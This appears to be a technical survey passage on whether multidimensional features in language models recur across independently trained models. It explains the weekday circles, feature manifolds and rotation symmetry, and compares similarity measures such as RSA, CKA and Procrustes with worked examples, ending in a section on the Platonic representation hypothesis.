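# Do multidimensional features recur across independently trained models?

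## What is a multidimensional feature, and what would count as finding it again?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. Much of their work treats each concept as a single direction in the space of those numbers, with movement along the direction meaning more or less of the concept. A multidimensional feature is a concept that needs more than one dimension. For example, in several models the seven days of the week lie around a circle in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday, and a circle needs two dimensions.

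Researchers usually find these shapes in one model at a time, and new models soon replace old ones. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) contrast this with physics, where the universe stays the same as evidence accumulates. Findings about one language model may not hold for a successor with different training data or a different architecture. If the same shapes recur in separately trained models, a map of one model helps researchers study the next. A monitor, meaning a small classifier that reads a model's activity in deployment and flags unsafe behaviour, might also carry over with modest adjustment. If the shapes do not recur, researchers have to study every new model from scratch. A shape could also recur while its role in the model's computation changes, in which case a description of the shape would carry over but a tool that depends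 on its role would not.

### Activations, directions and dictionaries

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns each token a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vector has 512 entries in Pythia-70m, a small research model, and 4,096 in Mistral 7B. The vector then passes through a series of layers (32 in Mistral 7B). In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, each layer computes an output from the vector and adds it back, so the vector is a running total to which every layer contributes. This running total is called the residual stream, and Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) made it central to its account of transformers. The vector at a given token and layer is called an activation, and can be pictured as a point in a space of 512 or 4,096 dimensions.

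A feature is a property of the input that the model represents in its activations. The idea that features are directions owes much to a 2013 finding that, in word vectors, "king" minus "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as though gender were a single direction. Later work found directions in large models for the sentiment of film reviews and for the Golden Gate Bridge. Strengthening the bridge feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet shifted its output towards the bridge. The linear representation hypothesis generalises from such cases. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form, in which all features are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. A feature that represents the weekdays as a circle contradicts the strong form but is compatible with the weak one.

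Models seem to represent far more features than they have dimensions, by giving them nearly perpendicular directions and having only a few active at once. The standard tool for unpacking them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation *x* as a sum

*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + …

Here the *d*'s form a large learned dictionary of directions, and nearly all the *z*'s are zero for any one input. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on non-zero terms. Many dictionary elements respond to something recognisable, such as words that begin with "w".

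### How the weekday circle came to light

No single element of an SAE's dictionary can represent a whole circle. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) trained small SAEs on artificial points spaced evenly around a circle to see how they would represent it. With ten dictionary elements available, the elements spread out around the circle, and only some were active for any one point. Two perpendicular directions could describe every point, but both would have to be active almost all the time, so the sparsity penalty favours many elements that each cover a short arc. Neighbouring elements then point in similar directions, so a circle in the model should appear in the dictionary as a cluster of elements with high cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way).

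To search for multidimensional features, Engels and colleagues grouped the dictionary elements by cosine similarity and rebuilt each activation using only the elements of one cluster. They then plotted the results along their principal components, the directions in which the points vary most. For GPT-2 small, they sorted about 25,000 elements from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly 500 by eye. For layer 8 of Mistral 7B, they grouped 65,536 elements into about 2,700 clusters with a simpler linking rule and inspected about 2,000.

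Each dot in the resulting plots is one occurrence of a token in ordinary text. In GPT-2, the dots for each day of the week form a clump, and the seven clumps form a ring in calendar order. Months and the years of the twentieth century also form rings. The ring usually appears in the second and third principal components. The first component tracks how strongly the feature is present and appears in the plot as distance from the centre, so the whole figure is closer to a cone. Days and months also form rings in Mistral 7B, where tokens for "weekend" fall between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" falls between December and January.

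### When is a feature irreducibly multidimensional?

A plot that looks like a ring does not prove that the feature needs two dimensions, since any two one-dimensional features also span a plane. Engels and colleagues therefore define when a candidate falls apart. Take a feature whose values are points in several dimensions, rotate and shift the axes in any way, and divide the coordinates into two groups, *a* and *b*. The feature is reducible if some rotation makes the distribution *p* of its values meet either of these conditions:

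- It is separable: *p*(*a*, *b*) = *p*(*a*) *p*(*b*), so knowing *a* gives no information about *b*.
- It is a mixture: for some share of inputs *b* is stuck at zero, and the values for those inputs do not overlap with the rest.

A feature is irreducible if no rotation shows it to be separable or a mixture. Latitude and longitude are separable because they are independent quantities, so they count as two features even though they occur together whenever a text names a place. Dog breeds are a mixture if every breed has its own axis. A poodle then has a value on the poodle axis and zero on the others, so what looks like one multidimensional feature is a bundle of simple ones that never occur together.

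Two unrelated directions, such as the sentiment of a text and the year it mentions, can take any combination of values, so the points fill out a rectangle. A circle can't be separated this way, because each horizontal position allows at most two vertical positions. Turning the axes does not help, since a circle looks the same from every angle. The definition requires full independence because the two coordinates of an evenly filled circle have zero correlation even though they depend on each other. The circle is not a mixture either, because a straight line meets it at most twice and so can hold no more than two of the seven days.

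Real activations are noisy and never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues replace the yes-or-no verdict with two scores. The separability index is

*S* = min *I*(*a*; *b*),

the smallest mutual information over all rotations, where mutual information measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In two dimensions they compute it at 1,000 angles. A high value means that no choice of axes makes the parts independent. The ε-mixture index is

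*M* = max P( |*v*·*f* + *c*| < ε √E[(*v*·*f* + *c*)²] ),

the largest share of the points *f* that fits inside a thin band around some line, with the direction *v* and offset *c* free to vary and the width ε set at 0.1. A high value suggests that many points belong to a lower-dimensional feature.

When the group ranked its 1,000 GPT-2 clusters by *S* × (1 − *M*), the weekdays came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th. The tests can thus pick out the circles without human inspection, but the ranking depends on how the two scores are combined. Another formula moved the months to 105th.

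The definition depends on how values are distributed over a body of text, so whether a feature counts as multidimensional can change with the text, and two models have to be compared on the same inputs. The definition is also purely statistical, so a shape can satisfy it without playing any part in the model's computation. It is unclear how many such shapes exist. Engels and colleagues found few that they could interpret, and did not know whether the models contain few or their method missed them. In *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026) built an autoencoder whose dictionary entries can describe curved regions such as ellipsoids, and found that multidimensional geometry is highly prevalent in language models. If that result holds up, the weekday circle is one of many such shapes.

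### Feature manifolds

*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) defines a feature as a metric space, meaning a set of values with a distance between any two of them. The years of the twentieth century form an interval, with distance |*x* − *y*| between years *x* and *y*. The dates of the year form a loop, on which 31 December is one step from 1 January. The representation manifold, which many researchers call the feature manifold, is the image of this space inside the model. The map from the space to the model is continuous and one-to-one, so nearby values go to nearby directions and different values go to different directions. The manifold can be a curve, a surface or just a set of points.

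From these assumptions it follows that the image has the same topology as the concept. An interval becomes a curve that may bend but does not cross itself, a loop stays a loop, and seven separate values become seven separate points. (The last case may be the right one for weekdays, which according to Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, behave more like seven discrete states than like a continuous ring.)

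Topology does not determine the distances between points on a feature. Modell and colleagues ordered the years in GPT-2 by their position along the curve and found a rank correlation with true order above 0.99, but recent years lay further apart than early ones. Distances along the curve fitted well, with a correlation of 0.99, only after they replaced each year with the logarithm of the number of years before 2019, when GPT-2 came out. They also re-examined the weekday and month circles of Mistral 7B in three dimensions and found that both bend up and down in the third, which a flat plot hides. They suggest that bending is useful because a layer that can only take weighted sums of its inputs can compute more functions of a value from a curve that winds through several dimensions than from a simple arc.

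### Why coordinates differ and shapes can survive

In *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication*, Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) trained a small network several times on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to compress each image to a point in a plane. Each run put the images in different places but kept the distances between them approximately the same, so the layouts were nearly rotated or mirrored copies of one another.

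*ARO* (2026) gives an exact reason why coordinates in a transformer are arbitrary. We can apply any rotation *R* to the output of every matrix that writes to the residual stream, and its inverse *R*ᵀ to the input of every matrix that reads from it. A reading matrix *W* then receives *Rx* instead of *x* and computes (*WR*ᵀ)(*Rx*) = *Wx*, as before. The usual normalisation step, RMSNorm, only divides a vector by its overall size, which rotation doesn't change. The rotated model therefore gives the same output as the original for every input, so both score equally on the training objective, and chance determines which orientation a run ends up with. Inside a layer, the choice is more limited. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) notes that where a network applies a function such as ReLU to each number separately, we can reorder the numbers but not rotate them.

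In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) measured the effect in nine Pythia-70m models trained from different random seeds. An SAE from one seed, applied to the middle and later layers of another, reconstructed the activations worse than always predicting their average. With one rotation fitted for each pair of models at each layer, the same SAE explained 85 to 99 percent of the variance. The fitted rotations looked like random draws from all possible rotations.

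This is good evidence that coordinates differ, but weaker evidence that they are the only difference. Even after rotation, the activity of individual SAE features correlated at only 0.25 to 0.44 on average between seeds. High reconstruction is also easier to reach than it sounds. In McCann's smaller test model, an SAE reconstructed real activations only slightly better than random noise with the same mean and covariance.

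The symmetry is not quite perfect in practice, because some individual coordinates carry special significance. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* tentatively attributes this to Adam, a training algorithm that rescales each coordinate separately. Even so, there is no reason to expect the 17th coordinate of one run to match the 17th of another.

A rotation preserves every distance and angle, so the weekday circle can lie in unrelated planes in two models and still be the same circle. Finding it again means comparing relations among the same inputs across the models, such as how far Monday lies from Tuesday and from Friday.

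### Four kinds of agreement

"The same circle" can mean several things, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for another.

| Agreement in | What it means for the weekdays in two models |
|---|---|
| Information | A classifier can read from either model's activations which day the text names |
| Arrangement | Each day has the same neighbours in both models, with Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday |
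| Distances | After rotation and scaling, one model's seven points land on the other's, uneven gaps included |
| Use | The circle has the same role in both models' computation, for instance in working out what day it is two days after Monday |

Agreement in information is the easiest kind to get. Gupta and colleagues could decode the day almost perfectly from Llama-3.1-8B at the weekday's own token, as expected, since that token is the name of the day. The classifier would do just as well if the model stored the days on seven perpendicular axes, with every day equally far from every other and no circle. A classifier may also fail only because the experimenter chose the wrong property to decode. Lee and colleagues cite a network trained on the board game Othello, where linear classifiers for black and white pieces reached 62 to 75 percent accuracy, while classifiers for "my piece" and "your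 piece" reached 99 percent.

The order of the days around the ring is a stricter test. Gupta and colleagues averaged the activations for each day in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL, then checked whether the shortest closed route through the seven averages followed calendar order. It did in every ring they fitted. Seven points can be joined by 360 different closed routes, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

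Two rings can have the same arrangement but different distances between their points. Seven evenly spaced days would sit about 51 degrees apart, but in Llama-3.1-8B the gaps between neighbouring days range from 44 to 60 degrees. Another model could keep the calendar order but have its wide gaps between different days. Similarly, the years in GPT-2 keep their order along the curve but are not evenly spaced.

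None of this shows that a model uses the feature. Engels and colleagues gave three models 49 prompts of the form "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 right and Llama 3 8B got 29, and intervening on their weekday circles changed the answers. GPT-2 also has a clear weekday circle but got only 8 right, about what random guessing would give, so its circle does not support this calculation.

### What "independently trained" covers

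Independently trained models start from separate random weights and go through separate training. They may still have a great deal in common, and what we can conclude from a recurring shape depends on how much they share.

The narrowest comparison is between runs that differ only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released nine new training runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, adding to the one existing run at each size. The seed changed the starting weights and how documents were shuffled and packed into training sequences, while the text collection, code and training settings stayed fixed. Classifiers read similar amounts of information from all seeds on seven linguistic tasks, such as labelling parts of speech. The models' answers to multiple-choice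 questions agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Finding the same shape across such runs rules out an accident of the starting weights, but the shape could still depend on that particular dataset or design.

Models from different developers differ in much more. GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B have different training data, sizes and tokenizers, which cut text into tokens. Different tokenizers can make activations harder to compare. In all three models that Gupta and colleagues studied, each weekday name is a single token, so there is one obvious activation to compare. If one model split "Wednesday" into two tokens, an experimenter would have to choose which token's activation to use, and a mismatch might reflect that choice.

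Moschella and colleagues give an idea of how similar word representations can be when the training data differ. They described about 20,000 English words in two older sets of word vectors, FastText and Word2Vec, by each word's similarity to 300 reference words, which removes the effect of rotation. The two descriptions of a word had an average cosine similarity of 0.86, against 0.01 for the raw vectors. Each word's ten nearest neighbours overlapped much less, at 0.34 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1.

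A shape that recurs across models from different developers is therefore stronger evidence than one that recurs across seeds. These models still aren't fully independent, because they are all transformers trained to predict text and their training data may overlap. A failure to recur is harder to interpret, because the models usually differ in data, tokenizer, size and architecture all at once, and any of these differences could be responsible.

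## How do RSA, CKA and Procrustes distances compare two models?

A researcher runs the same *n* inputs through both models and records one activation per input. These activations form the rows of a matrix *X* for the first model and a matrix *Y* for the second. Matching rows of *X* and *Y* belong to the same input, but their columns don't correspond, and the matrices may have different numbers of columns. For the weekdays, each matrix might have seven rows, each the average activation for one day, or thousands of rows, one for each time a day occurs in a text.

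Most measures first subtract each column's mean, which centres each cloud of points at the origin. In the formulas below, *X* and *Y* are already centred.

### RSA and CKA compare tables of relations

Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational similarity analysis*, proposed RSA for neuroscience. Researchers there wanted to test computational models against brain recordings, but nobody could say which unit of a model corresponds to which neuron. RSA avoids the problem by describing each input only through its distances to the other inputs. It has three steps:

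1. Compute the distance between every pair of rows in *X*. The result is an *n* × *n* table, the representational dissimilarity matrix.
2. Do the same for *Y*.
3. List the entries above the diagonal of each table, one per pair of inputs, and correlate the two lists.

As a formula,

RSA(*X*, *Y*) = corr( *d*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ), *d*(*y*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ) ) over all pairs *i* < *j*.

Seven weekdays give 21 pairs. The correlation is usually Spearman's, which uses only ranks, so a score of 1 means both models put the 21 pairs in the same order from closest to furthest apart. Euclidean and cosine distance are both common choices for *d*, and they can give different results.

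The two systems don't need to have any units in common, because the tables have one row per input. *Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* uses RSA to compare responses to the same 24 objects in brain scans, electrical recordings from the scalp and the layers of an image network.

CKA works in a similar way but uses dot products in place of distances. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a tool for comparing neural networks. Let *K* = *XX*ᵀ be the table of dot products between the first model's rows, and *L* = *YY*ᵀ the same table for the second. An entry of *K* is large and positive when two inputs lie in the same direction from the centre, and negative when they lie on opposite sides. Linear CKA treats each table as one long vector and takes the cosine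 of the angle between the two vectors:

CKA(*X*, *Y*) = Σ *K*ᵢⱼ*L*ᵢⱼ / ( √Σ *K*ᵢⱼ² · √Σ *L*ᵢⱼ² ).

The score is 1 when the tables are proportional. An equivalent formula shows when it is 0:

CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / ( ‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖ ),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Up to a constant, *Y*ᵀ*X* lists the covariance of every dimension of one model with every dimension of the other. CKA therefore adds up squared covariances, and it is 0 only if no dimension of one model varies together with any dimension of the other. Other versions of CKA replace the dot product with a different similarity function. Kornblith and colleagues found that one such version gave similar results in most of their experiments.

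RSA and CKA are closely related because the squared distance between two inputs can be computed from their similarities, as *K*ᵢᵢ + *K*ⱼⱼ − 2*K*ᵢⱼ. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) cites a proof that the two are equivalent if the tables are centred appropriately. The usual rank-based RSA skips that centring and uses only the order of the distances, so the two scores can differ in practice.

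### Procrustes lays one set of points over the other

The Procrustes method tries to superimpose the two clouds of points. He, Williams and Harvey (2026), in *How Data Augmentation Shapes Neural Representations*, describe the version that ignores size. First centre both clouds and divide each by its overall size, so that ‖*X*‖ = ‖*Y*‖ = 1. Then find the rotation or reflection *Q* that brings the points of *Y* as close as possible to their partners in *X*:

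distance(*X*, *Y*) = min ‖*X* − *YQ*‖ over all *Q* with *Q*ᵀ*Q* = *I*.

The best alignment can be computed directly with the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and another rotation. If *Y*ᵀ*X* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, the best alignment is *Q* = *UV*ᵀ, which keeps the two rotations and drops the stretch. The stretch factors σ₁, σ₂, … (the singular values) add up to the normalised Procrustes similarity *s*, which measures how well the clouds match and runs from 0 to 1. The squared distance left after alignment is 2 − 2*s*. Some researchers report the angle arccos *s*.

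For matrices that have not been scaled to size 1, the same similarity is

*s* = (σ₁ + σ₂ + …) / ( ‖*X*‖ ‖*Y*‖ ).

Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, point out that this formula works even when the models have different widths. They also prove that *s* equals the normalized Bures similarity, which uses only the tables *K* and *L*, so Procrustes and CKA can be computed from the same tables. CKA adds up the squares of the singular values of *Y*ᵀ*X*, while Procrustes adds up the singular values themselves. Squaring has a large effect on features with low variance, as the worked example below shows.

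### How much should a measure ignore?

Rotation is only one possible choice of what to ignore. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, define a family of distances

*d*(*X*, *Y*) = min ‖*X* − *YT*‖ over all *T* in a set *G*,

where *G* contains the transformations that don't count as a difference. If *G* contains only reorderings of the columns, the two models must match neuron for neuron. If *G* contains all rotations and reflections, the result is the Procrustes distance. To ignore any invertible linear map, they first whiten each cloud, which means stretching and squeezing it until its variance is the same in every direction, and then rotate. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how far to whiten.

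The fully whitened version is closely related to canonical correlation analysis (CCA). CCA finds a weighted sum of the columns of *X* and another of the columns of *Y* that correlate as strongly as possible, then a second pair uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The average correlation across these pairs summarises how well *X* and *Y* match.

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should not ignore every invertible linear map. There is a reasonable argument for ignoring them, since the next layer's weights can undo such a map, as they can a rotation, and keep the network's output the same. But networks trained from different starting weights have similar large principal components, so the relative size of directions seems to be a real common property, and a measure like CCA discards it. Their second reason is a theorem that once a layer has at least as many dimensions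 as there are inputs, a measure that ignores invertible linear maps gives the same score for any activations, provided that no input's activation is a weighted sum of the others'.

CCA is unsuitable for comparing the seven weekday averages in a layer of 4,096 dimensions. After centring, seven points in general position span six dimensions, and a linear map can carry any such set onto any other. CCA would therefore give a perfect score even when comparing the weekdays in one model with seven random vectors in the other.

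Two other measures appear in the studies that later sections discuss. Mutual nearest neighbours (mKNN) uses only local order. For each input *i*, let *A*ᵢ be the set of its *k* nearest neighbours in the first model and *B*ᵢ the set in the second. Then

mKNN = the average over *i* of |*A*ᵢ ∩ *B*ᵢ| / *k*.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives the expected score for unrelated models as *k*/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of items and *k* is the number of neighbours counted for each. For the seven days of the week with two neighbours each, the score expected by chance is 2/6, or one third.

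The Grassmann distance compares subspaces and ignores how the points lie inside them. Each model's columns span a subspace of *n*-dimensional space. Two subspaces of equal dimension meet at angles θ₁, θ₂, …, whose cosines are the correlations that CCA finds, and the distance is √(θ₁² + θ₂² + …). A circle and a long thin ellipse with the same labels on corresponding points are at distance 0 because a linear map turns one into the other.

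| Measure | Ignores rotation | Ignores overall scaling | Ignores any invertible linear map | True metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSA (Euclidean distance, rank correlation) | yes | yes | no | no |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no | no, but arccos(CKA) is |
| Procrustes, sizes kept | yes | no | no | yes |
| Procrustes, sizes removed | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Shape metric with reordering only | no | no | no | yes |
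| Shape metric after full whitening | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Average CCA correlation | yes | yes | yes | no |
| mKNN (Euclidean distance) | yes | yes | no | 1 − mKNN obeys the triangle inequality |
| Grassmann distance | yes | yes | yes | yes, for subspaces of equal dimension |

These differences correspond roughly to the kinds of agreement set out earlier. CCA and the Grassmann distance test whether the same information is available to a linear classifier. mKNN tests arrangement, CKA and Procrustes test distances, and rank-based RSA falls somewhere between arrangement and distances. None of them tests how the models use the information. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) makes this point about neuroscience, citing earlier work showing that CKA, CCA and Procrustes all measure how well the best linear readouts of two systems agree. Two systems can have readouts that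 agree and still be organised differently inside.

### Why the triangle inequality matters

A true metric gives a distance that is zero only between things that count as equivalent, is the same in both directions, and obeys the triangle inequality, which means the distance from A to C is never more than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C.

The triangle inequality matters when sorting fifty models into groups, but hardly at all when comparing only two. Clustering methods assume that if models A and C are both close to B, they can't be very far from each other, which isn't guaranteed without the triangle inequality.

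Whether the triangle inequality holds can depend on how a similarity is turned into a distance. Suppose the shapes of models A and B differ by an angle of 30 degrees, those of B and C by 30, and those of A and C by 60. The angles satisfy the inequality, since 30 + 30 = 60. But if the distance is 1 − *s*, where *s* is the cosine of the angle, the inequality fails. A and B are at distance 0.13, and so are B and C, but A and C are at distance 0.50, nearly twice the sum of the other two.

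Williams and colleagues found such violations in real data. They compared activity in 48 mouse brain regions, which form 1,128 pairs. Of these, 17 pairs were involved in at least one violation when the distance was 1 − *s*, and 14 when it was rank-based RSA. Violations were more common among 2,000 image networks, where about 10 percent of 100,000 sampled pairs violated the inequality at the first layer. Replacing 1 − *s* with the angle also changed how a clustering algorithm grouped the brain regions, although the two groupings were about 85 percent similar.

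A metric also lets researchers compare different kinds of change on a common scale. He and colleagues trained image networks with varying amounts of data augmentation (such as noise added to the training images) and three random seeds, then measured the shape distances between them on 10,000 unaltered images. Mild augmentation changed the representation about as much as a new seed did, and strong augmentation changed it more. When they left out the rotation step, the orderly pattern of distances disappeared, even among networks with the same seed.

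### A worked example with a weekday circle

Suppose two models each have a three-dimensional layer. In each layer, two dimensions represent the weekdays as a circle, with variance 1 in each dimension. The third represents something uncorrelated with the weekday, such as the length of the text so far, and has variance 10.

In the first case, the models share only the circle, and their third dimensions are unrelated to each other and to the weekdays. The singular values of the covariance table are then 1, 1 and 0. The CKA numerator is 1² + 1² = 2 and the denominator is 1² + 1² + 10² = 102, so the score is 0.02. The Procrustes numerator is 1 + 1 = 2 and the denominator is the total variance, 12, so the similarity is 0.17.

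Now let the models share only the third dimension, while their circles are unrelated. CKA is 100/102 and Procrustes is 10/12.

| What the models share | Linear CKA, whole layer | Procrustes similarity, whole layer | Either measure, circle's plane only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the circle | 0.02 | 0.17 | 1 |
| Only the other dimension | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0 |

The whole-layer scores alone would lead to the wrong conclusion about the weekday circle in both cases. The error is larger with CKA because it squares the variances. If the third dimension had variance 1, like the others, both measures would give the shared circle a score of 0.67. If it had variance 100, Procrustes would give 0.02 and CKA 0.0002.

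The RSA result depends on the exact values in the third dimension, but that dimension's large variance pushes the result in the same direction. The average squared distance between two inputs is twice the total variance, so the third dimension accounts for ten twelfths of that average.

Two models can each arrange the seven days of the week in a circle, yet the circles can be unrelated. Suppose the first model's circle follows calendar order, while the second places each day two steps further round than the day before it, so that the ring reads Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday. Both rings are regular heptagons and are indistinguishable without labels. With labels, the positions in one have zero covariance with the positions in the other, so CKA and Procrustes similarity are both exactly 0. mKNN with two neighbours is also 0, because no day has a neighbour in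 common between the two rings. Monday's neighbours, for example, are Sunday and Tuesday in the first and Thursday and Friday in the second. RSA gives −0.5, since the pairs that are closest together in the second ring are the furthest apart in the first. A classifier could still read the day perfectly from either model. Finding a ring in both models therefore doesn't show that they arrange the days in the same way, and a comparison has to track which point is which day.

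### What a whole-layer score can miss

The weekday circle probably accounts for a tiny part of the variance in real layers, because they have far more than three dimensions and most tokens in ordinary text aren't weekdays. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) showed that when noise of equal variance replaces any one principal component, CKA falls roughly in proportion to the square of that component's variance, and Procrustes similarity in proportion to the variance itself. They confirmed this on five sets of recordings from monkey brains.

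They also started with random noise and adjusted this artificial dataset step by step to make it more similar to a set of recordings, checking along the way what it contained. When they maximised CKA, the artificial data soon matched the largest principal component but matched smaller ones only at very high scores. When they maximised the Procrustes score, it matched the smaller components earlier. On one dataset, even with CKA close to 1, a classifier identified the animal's task less accurately from the artificial data than from the real recordings.

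Procrustes does better in these experiments partly because it is reported as an angle. When similarity is near 1, a small change in similarity corresponds to a large change in angle. For example, a similarity of 0.99 is an angle of 8 degrees, which becomes 0.91 on the rescaled score that Cloos and colleagues used.

*Geometric Stability* (2026) reports experiments that add noise only to the directions outside those that explain 90 percent of the variance. Small amounts left CKA above 0.999, though larger amounts lowered it. Deleting the single largest component, by contrast, changed CKA a great deal. A weekday circle could lie entirely within the remaining 10 percent of the variance, so CKA could miss differences in it.

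A low score can also mislead. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) considers networks that have the same important axes but different numbers of copies of each. An axis with many copies contributes more to every distance, so two networks that compute the same thing can have arbitrarily different RSA tables. The paper argues that correcting for what is irrelevant to the task reveals a common core geometry. This is a theoretical result for networks that solve hard tasks in a minimal way, and it is unclear how well large language models fit that description. The effect of copies on RSA doesn't depend on that assumption, and the top row of the worked example shows it.

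So a whole-layer score can't prove or rule out that two models share a weekday circle. Raw scores also tend to rise with the width and depth of the networks, even when the networks have nothing in common.

### Disagreement about the same networks

The choice of measure can change the conclusion. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks (a type of image network) with the same architecture but different starting weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which ought to be the layer at the same depth. They found the right layer 99.3 percent of the time with linear CKA, 45.4 percent with linear regression, and between 1.4 and 15.1 percent with five scores based on CCA. A researcher who used CCA would have concluded that the networks had little in common. But when Kornblith and colleagues repeated the test on transformers, every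 measure did reasonably well and one of the CCA scores was among the best, so these figures don't show that CKA is always better.

Cloos and colleagues compared recurrent networks of several designs with recordings from two areas of the monkey brain. Which networks resembled the brain most depended on the measure, and so did whether most of the networks did better than simple baselines. The threshold for a good score also varies by dataset. On one dataset, most of the task information was present at a Procrustes score of 0.5, while another required a score above 0.8.

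In *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) scored 27 representations of speech in fifteen languages by how closely each matched the well-documented acoustic layout of vowels, which is based on the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract. Across all 27, the rankings from RSA, CKA and Procrustes correlated at between 0.94 and 0.97. But the 27 included untrained networks and a model trained on images, which are easy to tell from the rest. Among the other 16, the correlations fell to between 0.78 and 0.91, and on English alone the correlation between RSA and Procrustes was only 0.64. The measures seem to agree less about small differences between models, which researchers often care about, than about large ones.

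In one study of speech models, the choice of vowels affected the results more than the choice of comparison method. The gap it was trying to measure, between trained models and simple acoustic features, was about 0.05, but two random choices of five English vowels gave gaps that differed by 0.15 on average. The rankings of the 16 representations also varied, with a correlation of only 0.31 between one choice of five vowels and another. These numbers are specific to vowels, but comparisons using the seven weekdays may have a similar problem because they have nearly as few items. The days are fixed, but a researcher still has to decide which sentences to use, whether to include "weekend", and, for months, how to handle "may" as a verb.

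Subtracting the mean can change whether two models look moderately or very similar. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, compared 44 vision and language models after whitening and a single rotation for each pair. For pairs of language models, the average cosine was 0.36 between the two models' vectors for the same concept, and 0.91 between their vectors for the same difference between concepts, such as dog minus cat. The first measure adds each model's mean back in, while in the second the means cancel out. A constant offset shouldn't count as a difference when comparing the shape of a weekday circle, because moving a circle doesn't change its shape.

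### Isolating the feature first

In the worked example, restricting the comparison to the circle's plane gave the right answer in both cases. With real models, we first have to find that plane. One way is to average each model's activations for each day of the week and keep the two or three directions in which the seven averages vary most. This method uses the days' names but not their order, so any calendar order that appears comes from the activations. Engels and colleagues isolated features using clusters of dictionary elements. A third method, supervised multidimensional scaling, searches for a subspace in which the points match a shape chosen in advance.

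The more freedom the search has, the easier it is to find a circle that isn't in the model's representations. If the seven days of the week are points in general position in 4,096 dimensions, a linear map can send them to any seven places in a plane, including a ring in alphabetical order. Testing the map on new sentences doesn't solve this problem, because a map that separates the seven days will also separate them in new sentences. A better test is to fit the map on six days and check whether the seventh lands in the gap. Another is to repeat the search with the days in shuffled orders. If those orders give rings that are just as good, the ring in calendar order isn't evidence that the model represents the days in a circle.

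The rotation between models can also be overfitted. It has one angle in a plane, plus a choice of whether to reflect, but about 8.4 million free parameters in 4,096 dimensions. Shang and colleagues fitted each rotation on one set of inputs and measured similarity on another. Williams and colleagues found that measures that ignore more kinds of difference need more inputs to give a stable value, and one of their measures was still rising at 10,000 images.

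Two dimensions may also be too few, since a flat projection hides bends like those in Mistral 7B's weekday circle. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that CKA and Procrustes distances are not well suited to highly curved manifolds. Both use straight lines through the space, but the natural distance between two years or dates runs along the curve.

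Finally, a high score in the right plane is weaker evidence than it seems that two models agree on distances. Suppose one model's days are evenly spaced around a circle, and in the other no day is more than 10 degrees from its even position. The Procrustes similarity is then at least 0.985, wherever the uneven gaps fall. Almost any two rings in calendar order will score close to 1. To claim that two models agree on distances as well as arrangement, researchers have to compare the gaps directly and check that the differences are no larger than the variation between samples of text.

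## Do whole representations converge once chance similarity is removed?

A similarity score means little until we know what two unrelated models would score. This matters most for the claim that neural networks in general are becoming more alike, because the best-known evidence for it compares models of very different sizes, and the score expected by chance depends on model size.

### The Platonic hypothesis

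*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposed that networks trained on different data with different objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and text correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that models trained on enough of either come to represent the world that produced both.

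Their first experiment compared 78 image models on 1,000 photographs, using mKNN with ten neighbours. Models that performed well on a larger share of 19 other image tasks agreed more with each other. The second experiment compared image models with language models, using 1,024 images and their captions from Wikipedia. The group gave the images to the image model and the captions to the language model, then checked whether each item had the same neighbours in both. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the image models.

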